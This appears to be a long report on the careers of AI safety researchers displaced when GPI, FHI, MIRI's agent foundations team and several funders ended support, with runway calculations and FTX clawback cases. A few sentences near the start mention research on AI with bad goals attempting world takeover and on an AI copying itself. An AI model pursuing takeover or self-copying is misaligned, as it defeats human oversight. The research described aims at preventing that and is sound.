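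Thornley has continued and expanded his research programme since leaving Oxford. Forethought's *Elliott Thornley* page lists a June 2026 article on risk-averse AI, which he wrote with MacAskill, another former GPI researcher. The idea is that an AI with bad goals would be less inclined to try to take over the world if it were risk-averse, because the attempt might fail. In July 2026, Thornley posted a piece on "tie training" as a way to make AI models generalize better.

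Caviola, a psychologist, gives his dates at GPI as 2023 to 2025 and is now an assistant professor at Cambridge, a post that appears to be permanent. He runs a laboratory there on digital minds, which continues his research at GPI on how people might react to AI systems that seem sentient.

Saad's case shows that an employer's name is a poor guide to a researcher's work. His website describes him as a senior research fellow at GPI, which no longer exists, so on that evidence alone he would be "unknown". But he is still doing the same research. In November 2025, nearly four months after the closure, he and Thornley published a piece on how gaps in an AI's preferences could stop it from copying itself. He, Caviola and Will Millership have also started *Digital Minds Newsletter*, which they announced as a way to keep up with research on AI consciousness.

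The available sources don't show where Bales went after GPI closed. He was its assistant director and wrote several papers on whether AI could take over from humanity. The *Adam Bales* page of Reuben College, the Oxford college where he also held a fellowship, describes him as still at GPI, so it is out of date. A journal published one of his papers on AI in 2025, but philosophy journals are slow, and he may have finished the work long before. He counts as "unknown", as do Mogensen, Thomas, Chen and Ghersengorin.

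Three of the eight are still doing the same research and five are unaccounted for. None is known to have left, so the share who left is between zero and 63 percent. MacAskill could be counted as a ninth case, because he now writes about AI with Moorhouse and Thornley, although GPI's final list has none of his papers under its AI headings. Counting him, four of the institute's 16 researchers have a known destination.

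Even a complete search from the staff page would miss people. Patrick Butlin, who works on how to tell whether an AI system is conscious, appears as GPI staff in the publication list but not on the staff page. At the end of 2025, he was helping to run a series of talks on AI agency.

### Universities, nonprofits and companies

The people from GPI who can be traced mostly stayed in universities, while those from FHI went to a wider range of places. Thornley and Caviola took university posts. At least five researchers who had left GPI before it closed also went to or stayed at universities: Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad went to Vanderbilt, Christian Tarsney to the University of Texas at Austin and Mattie Toma to Warwick Business School, while Hilary Greaves, the founding director, remained a professor at Oxford. GPI also ran a scheme for economics graduates who had not yet started a doctorate.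 Its closing page lists 14 placements from the scheme, all at universities or business schools.

Of the seven people traced from FHI, only Ord is clearly at a university. Sandberg is at a research centre, Long and Cotton-Barratt work with nonprofits, Armstrong started a company, and the record lists no employer for Bostrom or Drexler. The whole governance team also became an independent organization.

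One likely reason is the kind of work each institute rewarded. GPI's researchers published in philosophy and economics journals, and universities hire on the strength of such papers. FHI tried to protect its staff from academic pressures. Ough reports that they had no teaching duties and, over time, less and less need to publish in the usual academic way. This freedom helped attract people to FHI, but it may have left some of its junior researchers with a weaker case for a university job. FHI's researchers also had more options outside universities, since AI companies and policy groups have much more use for people who understand AI governance than for specialists in the ethics of future populations.

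However, the contrast is partly misleading. The five earlier leavers are easy to find because GPI's staff page lists them as affiliates, and an institute that wants academic collaborators will keep in touch with former staff who are professors. A researcher who left GPI for an AI company would have had less reason to be listed there. The 14 graduates were likely to go to universities because the scheme was meant to prepare them for doctoral study.

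The biggest gap in the record is how many people went to companies. Ough writes that FHI produced a generation of people who now work at the leading AI laboratories, in think tanks and in government, but he gives no numbers. Balwit at Anthropic is one example. Another is Jan Leike, who worked at FHI, then helped develop the technique of training AI models on human feedback, led alignment research at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic. He left FHI well before the freeze, so people were also moving from the institute to companies in its good years. None of the GPI researchers traced so far has joined a company, but 12 of the 16 remain untraced, so this may not mean much.

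## What happens to researchers when a nonprofit ends a research programme but carries on?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) parted with its agent foundations team at the end of June 2024 because its leaders no longer believed the research would produce results in time. MIRI could have afforded to keep the team. It expected to finish the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, and it hadn't run a fundraiser since 2019. The researchers then had to seek funding from people who knew about MIRI's doubts.

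### How MIRI lost hope in its research

MIRI was founded in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, then realized that greater intelligence would not automatically make an AI more moral, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such an AI safe. Agent foundations became its main work in 2013.

One problem the team worked on for years concerns an AI that can rewrite its own code. Before it switches to a new version, it has to judge whether that version will still pursue the same goals. The new version may be smarter, so the old one can't check its every move in advance and needs general reasons to trust it. Researchers call this the tiling problem because they want safety to carry over from each version to the next, like a pattern across tiles. The work is mostly definitions and proofs, and can take many years to affect a real AI system,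 if it ever does.

In 2017 MIRI started a second programme, which involved more engineering and became its main focus. Nate Soares, who then ran the organization, wrote in December 2020 that the programme had largely failed and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI cut back its alignment research over the following year. Its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when it had more staff than ever before, to $5.4 million in 2022. The agent foundations team survived these cuts with less support. A staff list from June 2024 would omit everyone who left during the cuts.

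MIRI turned to communications and policy in 2023, partly because the public proved easier to talk to than it had expected. In a TIME magazine article that March, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, and many readers with no background in the subject reacted sensibly. Later that year Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

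MIRI said in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that its new top priority was public communication and policy change. It had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

One MIRI staff member disagreed in a footnote to the strategy statement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that it should hire more people for experimental work. The staff member also wanted to use the agent foundations team's experience to build a theoretical basis for safety standards, which might have given the team a place in the new strategy.

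### The decision to part ways

Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the agent foundations team and acted as its sponsors inside MIRI. In June 2024, MIRI explained that rapid progress in AI had made them increasingly pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". Garrabrant and the others would continue as independent researchers, and MIRI praised their "stellar work".

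In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and their median answer was nine years. MIRI had been doing agent foundations research for about eleven years when it let the team go. If the median was roughly right, the team had nearly that long left, so lack of time can't have been the whole reason. Soares and Yudkowsky must also have thought that another nine years at the same pace would not get the team far enough.

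MIRI's leaders considered keeping the team by changing what it worked on or by making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, funded by donations restricted to that group. AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, already had such a sponsorship arrangement with MIRI. Under it, the team would have kept a legal home and an administration but would have had to raise its own budget. MIRI decided that parting ways "made the most sense" and didn't explain what was wrong with either option.

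Cost may have played some part. The 2025 count of the field lists ten people on MIRI's technical side. At a guess of $150,000 each, keeping them would have added $1.5 million to a 2025 budget that MIRI put at $6.5–7 million. If spending then held steady, MIRI's reserves would have lasted a little under two years, rather than about 2.4 years without the team. That is slightly below its target of at least two years, which would have been uncomfortable but hardly an emergency. Under fiscal sponsorship, outside donors would have provided the money anyway.

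Some people who cared about the research came to favour the split. One commenter on MIRI's announcement had drafted an open letter opposing the split, but never published it after talking to the team. The commenter now thought the researchers would be better off controlling their own money and agenda than "crammed into an org which was not hopeful about their work". Another reader thought funders who disliked MIRI's politics might support the mathematics once the two were separate.

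### Does a pause need someone to do the research?

Other readers thought MIRI was undermining its own plan. One argued that a pause in AI development is worth having because people can use the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor alignment research if it believes that someone has to solve alignment eventually.

Another commenter compared the goal to the product of the length of the delay and the rate at which researchers gain useful insights. More exactly, if *T* years are left without a pause and a pause adds *D* years, a team that contributes *s* insights a year contributes *s*(*T* + *D*) in total. With nine years left, the team would contribute 9*s* without a pause and 29*s* with a twenty-year pause, more than three times as much. MIRI's new strategy, if it succeeds, would therefore make the research it gave up more valuable.

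The objection is especially awkward for MIRI because its leaders think humanity will very likely lose everything without a long halt. On their view, the research would matter mainly in a world that gets a halt, where there would be plenty of time for it.

A MIRI employee replied that the organization still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The employee still thought it was good that the work existed. Lack of hope is a better answer than lack of time, because if *s* is close to zero, a long pause does little to improve the total. But it is also a harsher judgment of the team than the one in the announcement.

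Soares and Yudkowsky could also answer that the research can wait for smarter researchers. Both believe that people should not attempt to solve alignment at their present level of intelligence and should first find ways to make human minds more capable. The reader who raised the objection anticipated this and replied that those researchers would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to build on.

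Campaigning for a halt has to happen before anyone builds the dangerous systems, while research could in principle wait until the halt begins. That would justify spending MIRI's money on campaigning first if the researchers could simply resume their work later, but in practice they take other jobs and forget things, and nobody trains their replacements. How much MIRI's decision harmed its own plan therefore depends heavily on whether the team carried on without MIRI.

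### Abram Demski's route back to funding

Abram Demski, who wrote a well-known introduction to agent foundations with Garrabrant, said in August 2024 that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured any funding. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on discussions about the team's future, and later on grant applications and a job search, so the wind-down was already reducing research months before anyone left.

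People inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue with roughly the same research. He did, mostly stopped worrying about money to stay sane, and set up a Patreon page where supporters could pay him monthly. He didn't expect it to become his main income. One reader urged him to add a $10,000-a-month tier, enough to cover a full researcher's salary, and asked again for a higher tier after someone quickly took the $500 one.

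Demski also wanted to do more of his work in public. MIRI had for years kept its research private by default, for fear of helping people build dangerous AI, and working in secret had left him feeling somewhat burned out. The policy probably made leaving harder, because grantmakers who have never worked at MIRI can judge its former researchers only by what they were allowed to publish.

His position had improved a lot by January 2026, when he posted his *Understanding Trust Project Update*. During 2025 he had raised funding for his research in both 2025 and 2026, and he was starting to raise money for 2027. The grants did not cover the second half of 2024, but he had some financial runway beyond the grants.

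He had also published two papers. He drafted the first, *Understanding Trust*, in 2024, and two of the four people he mentored in spring 2025 became co-authors. The paper treats an agent's changes to itself as a special kind of action with known and certain effects. Its successor, *Communication & Trust*, drops that assumption and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. For instance, a robot that reaches across a hot stove may damage its own circuits without deciding to modify itself. Demski calls the second paper an incremental improvement.

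Abram Demski is a research scientist at AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, according to his MATS page. He is also a mentor at MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. His current project uses logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and others developed at MIRI for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Demski uses one logical-induction reasoner to represent human science and philosophy and another to represent AI progress, then asks when the first should trust the second.

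He has put aside some of his older questions about ideal decision-making to work on questions closer to what happens in AI companies. He still fits under "same research programme elsewhere" because he is still studying trust between an agent and a smarter successor, as he was before.

### Garrabrant, Eisenstat and the rest

AFFINE resembles what one commenter was trying to arrange in June 2024. This person had spent several weeks helping the team look for a fiscal sponsor and expected to find one for most of its members. But the researchers had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda, so the most likely short-term solution was an umbrella organization in which each person pursued their own ideas. A second commenter preferred this arrangement and thought that a shared agenda should emerge from the research, if at all.

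The new organization, AFFINE, is much poorer than the old one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $165,000 for AFFINE's technical research and $79,000 for its work on algorithm design. In 2026 the fund recommended two more grants for the technical research, of $37,000 and $166,000. AFFINE is also the name of a month-long alignment seminar that has brought thirty fellows to the Czech Republic, with Demski among the mentors. AFFINE's core team asked donors for enough money to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months while planning the next seminar.

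Sam Eisenstat, who was probably also on the team, has done better. In 2025 the fund recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program. Eisenstat has since produced a theory of how minds form concepts, called condensation, which Demski reviewed in *Condensation* in November 2025. Ordinary compression makes a body of information as small as possible but mixes everything together, so a reader may have to unpack all of it to find one fact. Condensation also saves space, but it sorts the information into separate pieces, so a typical question needs only a few of them. Demski draws this contrast in *Condensation and Relevance*, a post that came out of conversations with Eisenstat, so the two evidently still work on each other's ideas.

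Half of Eisenstat's grant goes through MIRI, and the other half goes through Ashgro, a charity that also received AFFINE's 2025 money. A year after MIRI decided against sponsoring the whole team, it was therefore receiving restricted money for research by someone who had probably been on that team. Eisenstat may never have left MIRI completely. He too counts under "same research programme elsewhere", although that category only partly fits him.

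Garrabrant is the only member MIRI named in its announcement and the hardest of the three to trace. The *Natural abstractions* page of Shallow Review, a survey of alignment research, lists a paper on "factored space models" that he wrote with Eisenstat and four others. The paper is about how causes at one level of description relate to causes at another, which is close to his earlier interests. MIRI expected him to continue his research, but he may have done this work while still at MIRI, so he counts as "unknown", like Adam Bales of the Global Priorities Institute.

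Two of the three are therefore still in the same research programme and one is untraced, so the exit rate is between zero and 33 percent. If the team really had ten members, eight are untraced and the upper limit rises to 80 percent. The three are also the easiest members to find, because they have published under their own names for years. A younger mathematician who had spent two years on private research would have had a much weaker case for funding.

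### A former employer among the judges

The agent foundations researchers had to overcome MIRI's published doubts. When they applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, they also faced Soares and Bourgon, who were two of the six evaluators on its main panel.

This did not necessarily hurt them, because the fund's method gives no single evaluator a veto. Each evaluator estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant. The funder, in this case Jaan Tallinn, decides how far to defer to each evaluator, and software combines their estimates. The fund designed the system to favour projects that excite at least one evaluator, not only those that excite all of them. For example, the main panel recommended nothing for AFFINE's work on algorithm design, but a separate panel recommended $64,000 and a calculation based on the average of all the evaluators added $15,000, which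 made up the $79,000.

That zero doesn't establish what MIRI's leaders thought, because the panel's figures don't show how each member voted. The same panel recommended $251,000 for Eisenstat, the largest single part of his grant, and Soares and Bourgon may have been in favour of it. A person can think a line of research is a poor use of their own organization's money and still want another donor to pay for it.

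At least one major funder did not treat MIRI's verdict as final. In that round, the fund recommended a total of $837,000 for AFFINE and Eisenstat, about half of the $1.6 million it recommended for MIRI. Most of MIRI's share, $1.39 million, depended on matching donations from others, but the grants to AFFINE and Eisenstat did not.

MIRI's stated reason for ending the programme probably helped its researchers find new funding. When an organization closes for lack of money, the obvious funders have already said no by the time its staff start looking. The agent foundations team had instead lost the confidence of two people, who thought time was too short. Any funder who expected more time, or hoped for a pause, could disagree with them without having to explain why other funders had said no. The split may even have brought in new money, as one commenter had hoped. Tallinn has supported this kind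 of research for years, but the fund names Dustin Moskovitz alongside him as a source of the 2026 grants to AFFINE.

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager in 2024, later ended up in much the same position as the mathematicians, though by choice. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, she wrote that she had left MIRI on good terms near the beginning of 2026, was now independent and was waiting to hear about her own application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. She also told a reader who thought MIRI had given up technical research that it had never stopped, but that the research had become a much smaller part of its work.

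### A contractor who no longer knew what to work on

The agent foundations researchers at least knew what they wanted to do next, but a contractor on a different MIRI project did not. The contractor had worked on it full-time for about a year when it ended in September 2023, and later described what followed in *Retrospective 12 sic months since MIRI*.

The contractor summed up MIRI's traditional view as being that its own research was hard and terrible, but nobody else's had any chance of making AI safe. When the project ended, the contractor had to work out whether that was true before deciding where to apply. They planned to spend the rest of September on this, but it took two months longer. By the end, they dreaded sitting down at their desk and were avoiding people because they were embarrassed by how little they had to show.

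They escaped by giving up on the question and taking whatever training was on offer. In January 2024 they went to London for ARENA, a course in machine learning engineering, where talking with other participants soon led to a testable research idea. They then led two small teams of volunteers through a mentoring programme. By the summer they had a job at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded mainly by the US Department of Defense. Their team helps the government prepare for security incidents involving AI.

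At least nine months passed between the two jobs. Secrecy rules prevent the contractor from saying much about the new one. It counts as "other AI safety work" if those incidents include serious harm from advanced AI, and as "related work" if it is mostly ordinary cybersecurity. In either case, the contractor has not left the field, but no longer does MIRI's kind of research.

This was one person, who wrote partly to criticize their own habits, and plenty of people get stuck between jobs for other reasons. But the trouble they describe seems more likely after a strategic decision than after a bankruptcy. Staff whose employer drops a project it could still afford have reason to ask whether the work was worth doing, while staff who lose their funder can go on believing in it. If the same employer also taught them that the alternatives are worse, they have no obvious choice of what to work on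 next.

### When the employer has other work to offer

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, closed a team in mid-2025 with much less disruption. The team compared priorities within the funder's work on global catastrophic risks, such as pandemics and dangerous AI. The funder made no public announcement, and the change became more widely known only when someone mentioned it in an online forum and the team's last leader replied with an explanation.

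According to this account, the team had never really found a role. A similar team worked well on the funder's global health side, where researchers can often learn something useful by reading an unfamiliar literature and building a quantitative model. But the specialists who made grants on AI and biosecurity already knew their fields better than a central team could. The team helped them with assorted projects and tried to improve how the funder evaluates grants. Senior managers decided that the team was not on course to answer their most important strategic questions, and that its members' time would be better spent on something else.

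Most of the researchers seem to have moved to other parts of the organization. They still count as displaced, but they didn't have to find a new funder or defend their old work to one. Their number and names aren't on record, so they can't be included in any exit rate. A second research team at the same funder, which studied broad questions about worldview and priorities, wound down later in 2025 because its members left for other jobs, so they don't count as displaced.

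Both employers had money, so the difference from MIRI lies mainly in how well the remaining work suited the researchers. Research and grantmaking overlap a good deal at Coefficient Giving, so a researcher can move to a grantmaking team and use many of the same skills. MIRI was hiring people to write for the public and advise governments. A mathematician who has spent ten years on proofs about self-modifying agents may be no better at that work than anyone else, and may not want to do it. MIRI considered giving its team a new focus, but the members mostly wanted to continue their existing work.

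Some interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have reportedly had to move more than once. Conjecture, an AI company with a safety mission, is said to have ended its interpretability work, and some of its staff then went to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo reportedly ended its own interpretability work later, and some of the same people moved to Goodfire, a company that specializes in the subject. It is not established how many people made each move, so the exit rates here exclude them too.

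If those reports are right, the interpretability researchers had better commercial prospects than the agent foundations team. Companies want to understand their own models, and a business like Goodfire can try to sell them tools for doing so. Nobody yet sells proofs about when one reasoner should trust another, so Demski and Eisenstat depend on a handful of donors.

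## How does the loss of a funder reach people's jobs?

A nonprofit that loses a funder can usually keep paying salaries for a while. How long depends on how much of its income came from that funder and how much it has saved. It has to keep some of those savings for notice pay, so people can lose their jobs while there is still money in the bank.

### How long the money lasts

Imagine a nonprofit with ten employees whose income just covers its costs of $100,000 a month. One funder provides 70 percent of that income, and the group has reserves of $600,000. When the funder stops paying, $30,000 a month still comes in, so the group has to take the other $70,000 from its reserves, which last about 8.6 months.

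The director can't plan on all of that time, because the group will owe its staff notice pay if it has to dismiss them. If notice pay for all ten comes to $240,000, the group has only $360,000 to spend, which lasts about 5.1 months. Spending the notice money too would add about three and a half months, but the group would then have nothing to pay people when they leave.

| What happens to the invented nonprofit | Monthly shortfall | Reserves it can spend | Runway |
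|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 70% of its income, keeps nothing for notice pay | $70,000 | $600,000 | 8.6 months |
| Loses 70%, keeps $240,000 for notice pay | $70,000 | $360,000 | 5.1 months |
| Loses 70%, keeps notice pay, dismisses four of the ten at once | $30,000 | $360,000 | 12 months |
| Loses 70%, keeps notice pay, may have to return $300,000 | $70,000 | $60,000 | 0.9 months |
| Loses only 20%, keeps $240,000 for notice pay | $20,000 | $360,000 | 18 months |

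Dismissing four people immediately more than doubles the time the group can keep employing the other six. The group pays $96,000 in notice to the four and sets aside $144,000 for the other six people's notice, but its costs fall to $60,000 a month. A careful director may therefore start layoffs within weeks of learning that the funding will end, even with $500,000 in the bank.

Advance warning also helps a great deal. If the departing funder made a final grant worth six months of its usual support, the group could keep all ten people for about 11 months instead of five. A researcher who lives on a personal grant is much worse off than any of the ten employees, because the grant may be their whole income and nobody owes them notice pay.

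### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The largest shock of this kind came in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. FTX's Future Fund had been making grants for less than nine months. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June, of which 76, worth about $20 million, were for AI. By August the AI safety total had reached about $32 million, although the fund may not have paid all of it. For comparison, Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023.

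FTX and its founders also funded AI by other routes. According to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, The New York Times counted more than $530 million that they had given or promised to over 70 AI organizations. Anthropic received $500 million of this, so the others shared about $30 million.

Many of the fund's recipients had no employer to fall back on. Nearly half of the 262 grants were for less than $50,000. More than 30 grants, ranging from $1,450 to $175,000, paid for individuals to learn new skills or change careers. Thomas Kwa, for example, received $37,500 for AI safety research. The fund had also given over 100 people their own grantmaking budgets, and it usually approved their choices within 72 hours. In one case it approved a grant within a day so that a law graduate could go into biosecurity policy instead of accepting a law firm's offer. The fast approvals brought in people who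 might otherwise have gone into other fields, and these people then depended on a funder with almost no track record.

When FTX failed, the fund's five-person team resigned and warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Nobody seems to have published a list of those grants. In June the team had expected to make about $25 million more in grants soon, across all its causes, but nobody has said how many of them it paid. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023), a Reuters report, describes researchers at leading universities who never received promised money and others who were trying to repay theirs before anyone ordered them to.

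### Who had to give money back

A bankrupt company's estate can try to recover gifts the company made before it failed, so that it can repay customers and other creditors. In the United States this is easiest for payments made in the 90 days before bankruptcy, but FTX's estate had until November 2024 to pursue earlier grants too. A charity with unspent FTX money therefore had to decide whether to keep paying salaries with it. Setting aside $300,000 for a possible claim would cut the invented nonprofit's runway from five months to less than one.

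According to *FTX Examiner Report*, FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the larger ones first. Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, asked the court to approve a settlement of $22.5 million. *Habryka's Quick takes* notes that this equaled everything the charity had received from FTX in 2022. Effective Ventures replied that it had already secured the money and that none of its projects would have to contribute, so the settlement itself probably caused no job losses.

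The estate also looked into recovering $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, according to GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers*. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Chasing $5M Spent on 'Right-Wing' Conference Venue* records a claim for about $5 million more, which was spent on a conference venue. The venue belonged to Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that also runs LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's early discussion took place.

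The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received $1.25 million from FTX. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it would set the money aside. By 2024 it had returned the grant, less its legal and administrative costs. ARC called the decision straightforward because it had spent little of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It acknowledged that the choice was harder for groups that had already spent their grants and had worse prospects of raising more.

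Lightcone was one of those groups. By the time FTX went bankrupt, Lightcone had spent its grant or committed it in contracts, partly for renovations. It ran out of money in early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. It asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined to fund the repayment, and the other fund gave barely enough to keep Lightcone going.

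Van Nostrand's account in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* suggests that small recipients were mostly left to decide for themselves whether to return the money. She had received $33,000 and spent four fifths of it. She got one email that claimed to come from the estate, took it for a scam and heard nothing more. After the deadline for claims, she spent months trying to return the rest, but the estate didn't answer. She was a freelancer with savings and several clients, so she could drop the FTX project as soon as the rumours started.

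### Jobs lost and jobs saved

Open Philanthropy offered emergency support to people whose FTX grants had fallen through. It records a total of $753,162 for individuals' career transitions, listed separately from its support for organizations, but doesn't say how many people shared the money. At $50,000 each, that total would have covered about 15 people for a year.

Surprisingly few job losses are on record. The clearest are those of the Future Fund's team: Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill. They resigned, but they can reasonably be counted as displaced because they could no longer make or process grants and their jobs were unlikely to survive the bankruptcy. MacAskill's later work counts as "other AI safety work" and Balwit's, at Anthropic, as "related work". The other three count as "unknown" until someone checks, though they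 are prominent enough that they should be easy to trace. The exit rate is therefore between 0 and 60 percent, or between 20 and 80 percent if Balwit's move counts as an exit.

Van Nostrand knew one grantee who had quit her job and moved to another country because she assumed the FTX money would always be there. She had to move back and start again. Van Nostrand doesn't say what the grantee worked on, so she may not have worked in AI safety. No one has documented where any of the more than 30 people with career grants went, so anywhere from none to all of them could have left the field.

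ARC is the best-documented case of an organization that lost an FTX grant without any reported layoffs. Lightcone also survived, but closed the shared offices it had run for people in the field. *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* quotes someone who helped build the offices as writing that their trust in the wider community had been falling for some time and that the FTX collapse gave that decline "a substantial boost". An organization can lose people through declining trust even after it has replaced the money.

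The field kept growing after FTX collapsed, so other funders evidently still created jobs. But newcomers may have filled those jobs while some of the FTX grantees gave up.

### Good Ventures narrows what it will fund

After FTX collapsed, the field depended even more on Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation that funded Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz later wrote that while FTX was around, "it felt like plurality was happening". After the collapse, he again became fixated on how much depended on him.

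In 2024 Good Ventures decided to drop a handful of causes and, by default, not to take on new ones in the near future. The dropped causes made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving, and it still planned to give more overall. But a sum that is trivial to a large funder can be most of a small group's budget. The invented nonprofit received $840,000 a year from its main funder. That was 70 percent of its income, but about 0.2 percent of what Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave to AI safety in 2025.

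Open Philanthropy apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise but did not publish a full list of what Good Ventures would stop funding. Several of the known areas concern animals. The AI-related area Open Philanthropy named was research on whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration, which its staff had wanted to explore. A later update suggests Good Ventures had also been reluctant to fund some right-of-centre work on AI policy and some broad research on humanity's future.

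The timing was bad for the digital minds researchers at the two Oxford institutes. The Future of Humanity Institute closed the same year. Open Philanthropy did not announce that Good Ventures was again open to funding digital minds research until 1 October 2025, two months after the Global Priorities Institute closed. The three researchers who can be traced, Long, Caviola and Saad, continued their research.

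Lightcone was probably the best-known AI-related group to lose support. Its chief executive, Oliver Habryka, argued that the new policy amounted to a blacklist of the rationality community, the circle around LessWrong from which MIRI and much of the early field came. Moskovitz replied that he had first tried to be more selective, but that he needed a broader rule because he had disagreed with the results of too many grants and his first impressions hadn't reliably predicted which ones he would regret. Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, treats Lightcone's later money troubles as a sign of wider changes in the movement's funding, which he attributes largely to FTX.

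Good Ventures could have afforded all these areas. Moskovitz explained that each controversial grant also caused him stress and used up his energy, attention and political influence, which he called "more finite than capital". A grantee in this position needs a different donor who is willing to defend it, even if its work is cheap, and it may run out of money before it finds one.

No public record links a layoff to the 2024 change. This is weak evidence that there were none, because Good Ventures never published the list of grantees and a group of three people can shrink to two without an announcement.

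### A fund that closed with money left

The Long-Term Future Fund still had money when it closed in 2026. Its managers wanted to spend their time on other work, such as research and running organizations. They also found that some of their favourite grants, including those to individuals and for-profit companies, caused a lot of legal work and risk for the charity that housed the fund. They did not hand the fund's name to a new team because they thought donors had trusted them personally.

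The fund mattered more to people between jobs than its size suggests. Its typical AI safety grant was about $25,000, roughly a tenth of Open Philanthropy's, and it regularly paid individuals for a few months of research or training. The old managers were to oversee the distribution of up to three-quarters of the remaining balance, mainly through a new platform, Lightcone Commons. The rest was seed money for the Transformative AI Fund, which has an overlapping purpose and also takes applications from individuals at any time. With permission, the managers passed pending applications on to Lightcone Commons so that those applicants didn't have to start over.

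Lightcone Commons opens the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method to more donors, who split the cost of projects that several of them like. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to pay out $15–25 million, with recommendations by about 23 October 2026. He tentatively listed eight donors, including Jaan Tallinn ($10 million), Moskovitz (about $5 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund (about $2 million).

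Even with eight donors, the loss of one could have led to the loss of another. Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on another $10 million from the other seven, and any donor could withdraw. At the minimum amounts on the list, those seven had promised about $14.3 million. Without Moskovitz, that total would have fallen to $9.3 million, and Tallinn's money might then have been lost too.

The timetable is also slow for someone who has just lost a job. A person who applied the day after the August deadline would wait about five months for a recommendation, and the donors would then have two months to pay. The invented nonprofit, with 5.1 months of runway, would have dismissed its staff by then. Lightcone Commons tries to solve this by letting donors give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If a later round backs the same project, that round repays the budget.

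Other funders are faster but smaller. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* offered $1 million in July 2026 in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. It accepted applications from individuals and people changing careers, and promised decisions about two weeks after its priority deadline. *Find funding fast* recommends two more sources for their speed: BlueDot's Rapid Grants and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. A few such grants can support one researcher for several months, but they aren't enough to keep a team of ten employed.

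The larger sums are hard to win. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists to fund alignment research. It chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications.

### What the money from AI companies' staff will change

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and many of its employees plan to give away part of their shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the company's matching gifts would add about $53 billion at a share price of $95. If one percent of that $76 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $760 million. All the funders on the bulletin of AI safety funders together gave perhaps $570 million in 2025.

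For displaced staff, the main benefit of new money would be a larger number of potential funders. MIRI's former researchers found support because some donors disagreed with MIRI's leaders. A team that has to leave its host organization could also become independent more easily if it had several possible backers. New money should also create vacancies at existing organizations, where most people who lose a job will look first.

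Most of this money isn't available to nonprofits yet. Employees may have to wait up to 180 days after the share sale, until mid-May 2027, before they can sell or give away most of their shares. If the invented nonprofit had lost its funder on 1 December 2026, it would have run out of spendable reserves before then, in early May. Employees may also put shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that let donors take a tax deduction now and choose the recipients later, with no deadline. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) found that nonprofits weren't counting on getting money quickly. Any money that does arrive will be too late for Arkose, AI Safety Support and the Center for AI Policy.

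The other sums in the headlines are less certain to reach safety groups. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the offer price, but the pledges are not legally binding and the founders haven't decided who will receive the money. The company has also put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends the fund for other kinds of giving and will continue much of its AI safety research inside the company. Anthropic has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying, so groups that press for legislation will need other funding. It separately gave $40 million in 2026 to one such group, Public First Action.

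Someone also has to decide which applicants to fund. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, in which Mowshowitz was an evaluator. The fund had more money and better applicants than before, but even after a first filter, each evaluator had over 200 applications to review in about 30 hours, or about nine minutes each. Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times that long and still felt short of time. Such haste further disadvantages junior researchers with little published work.

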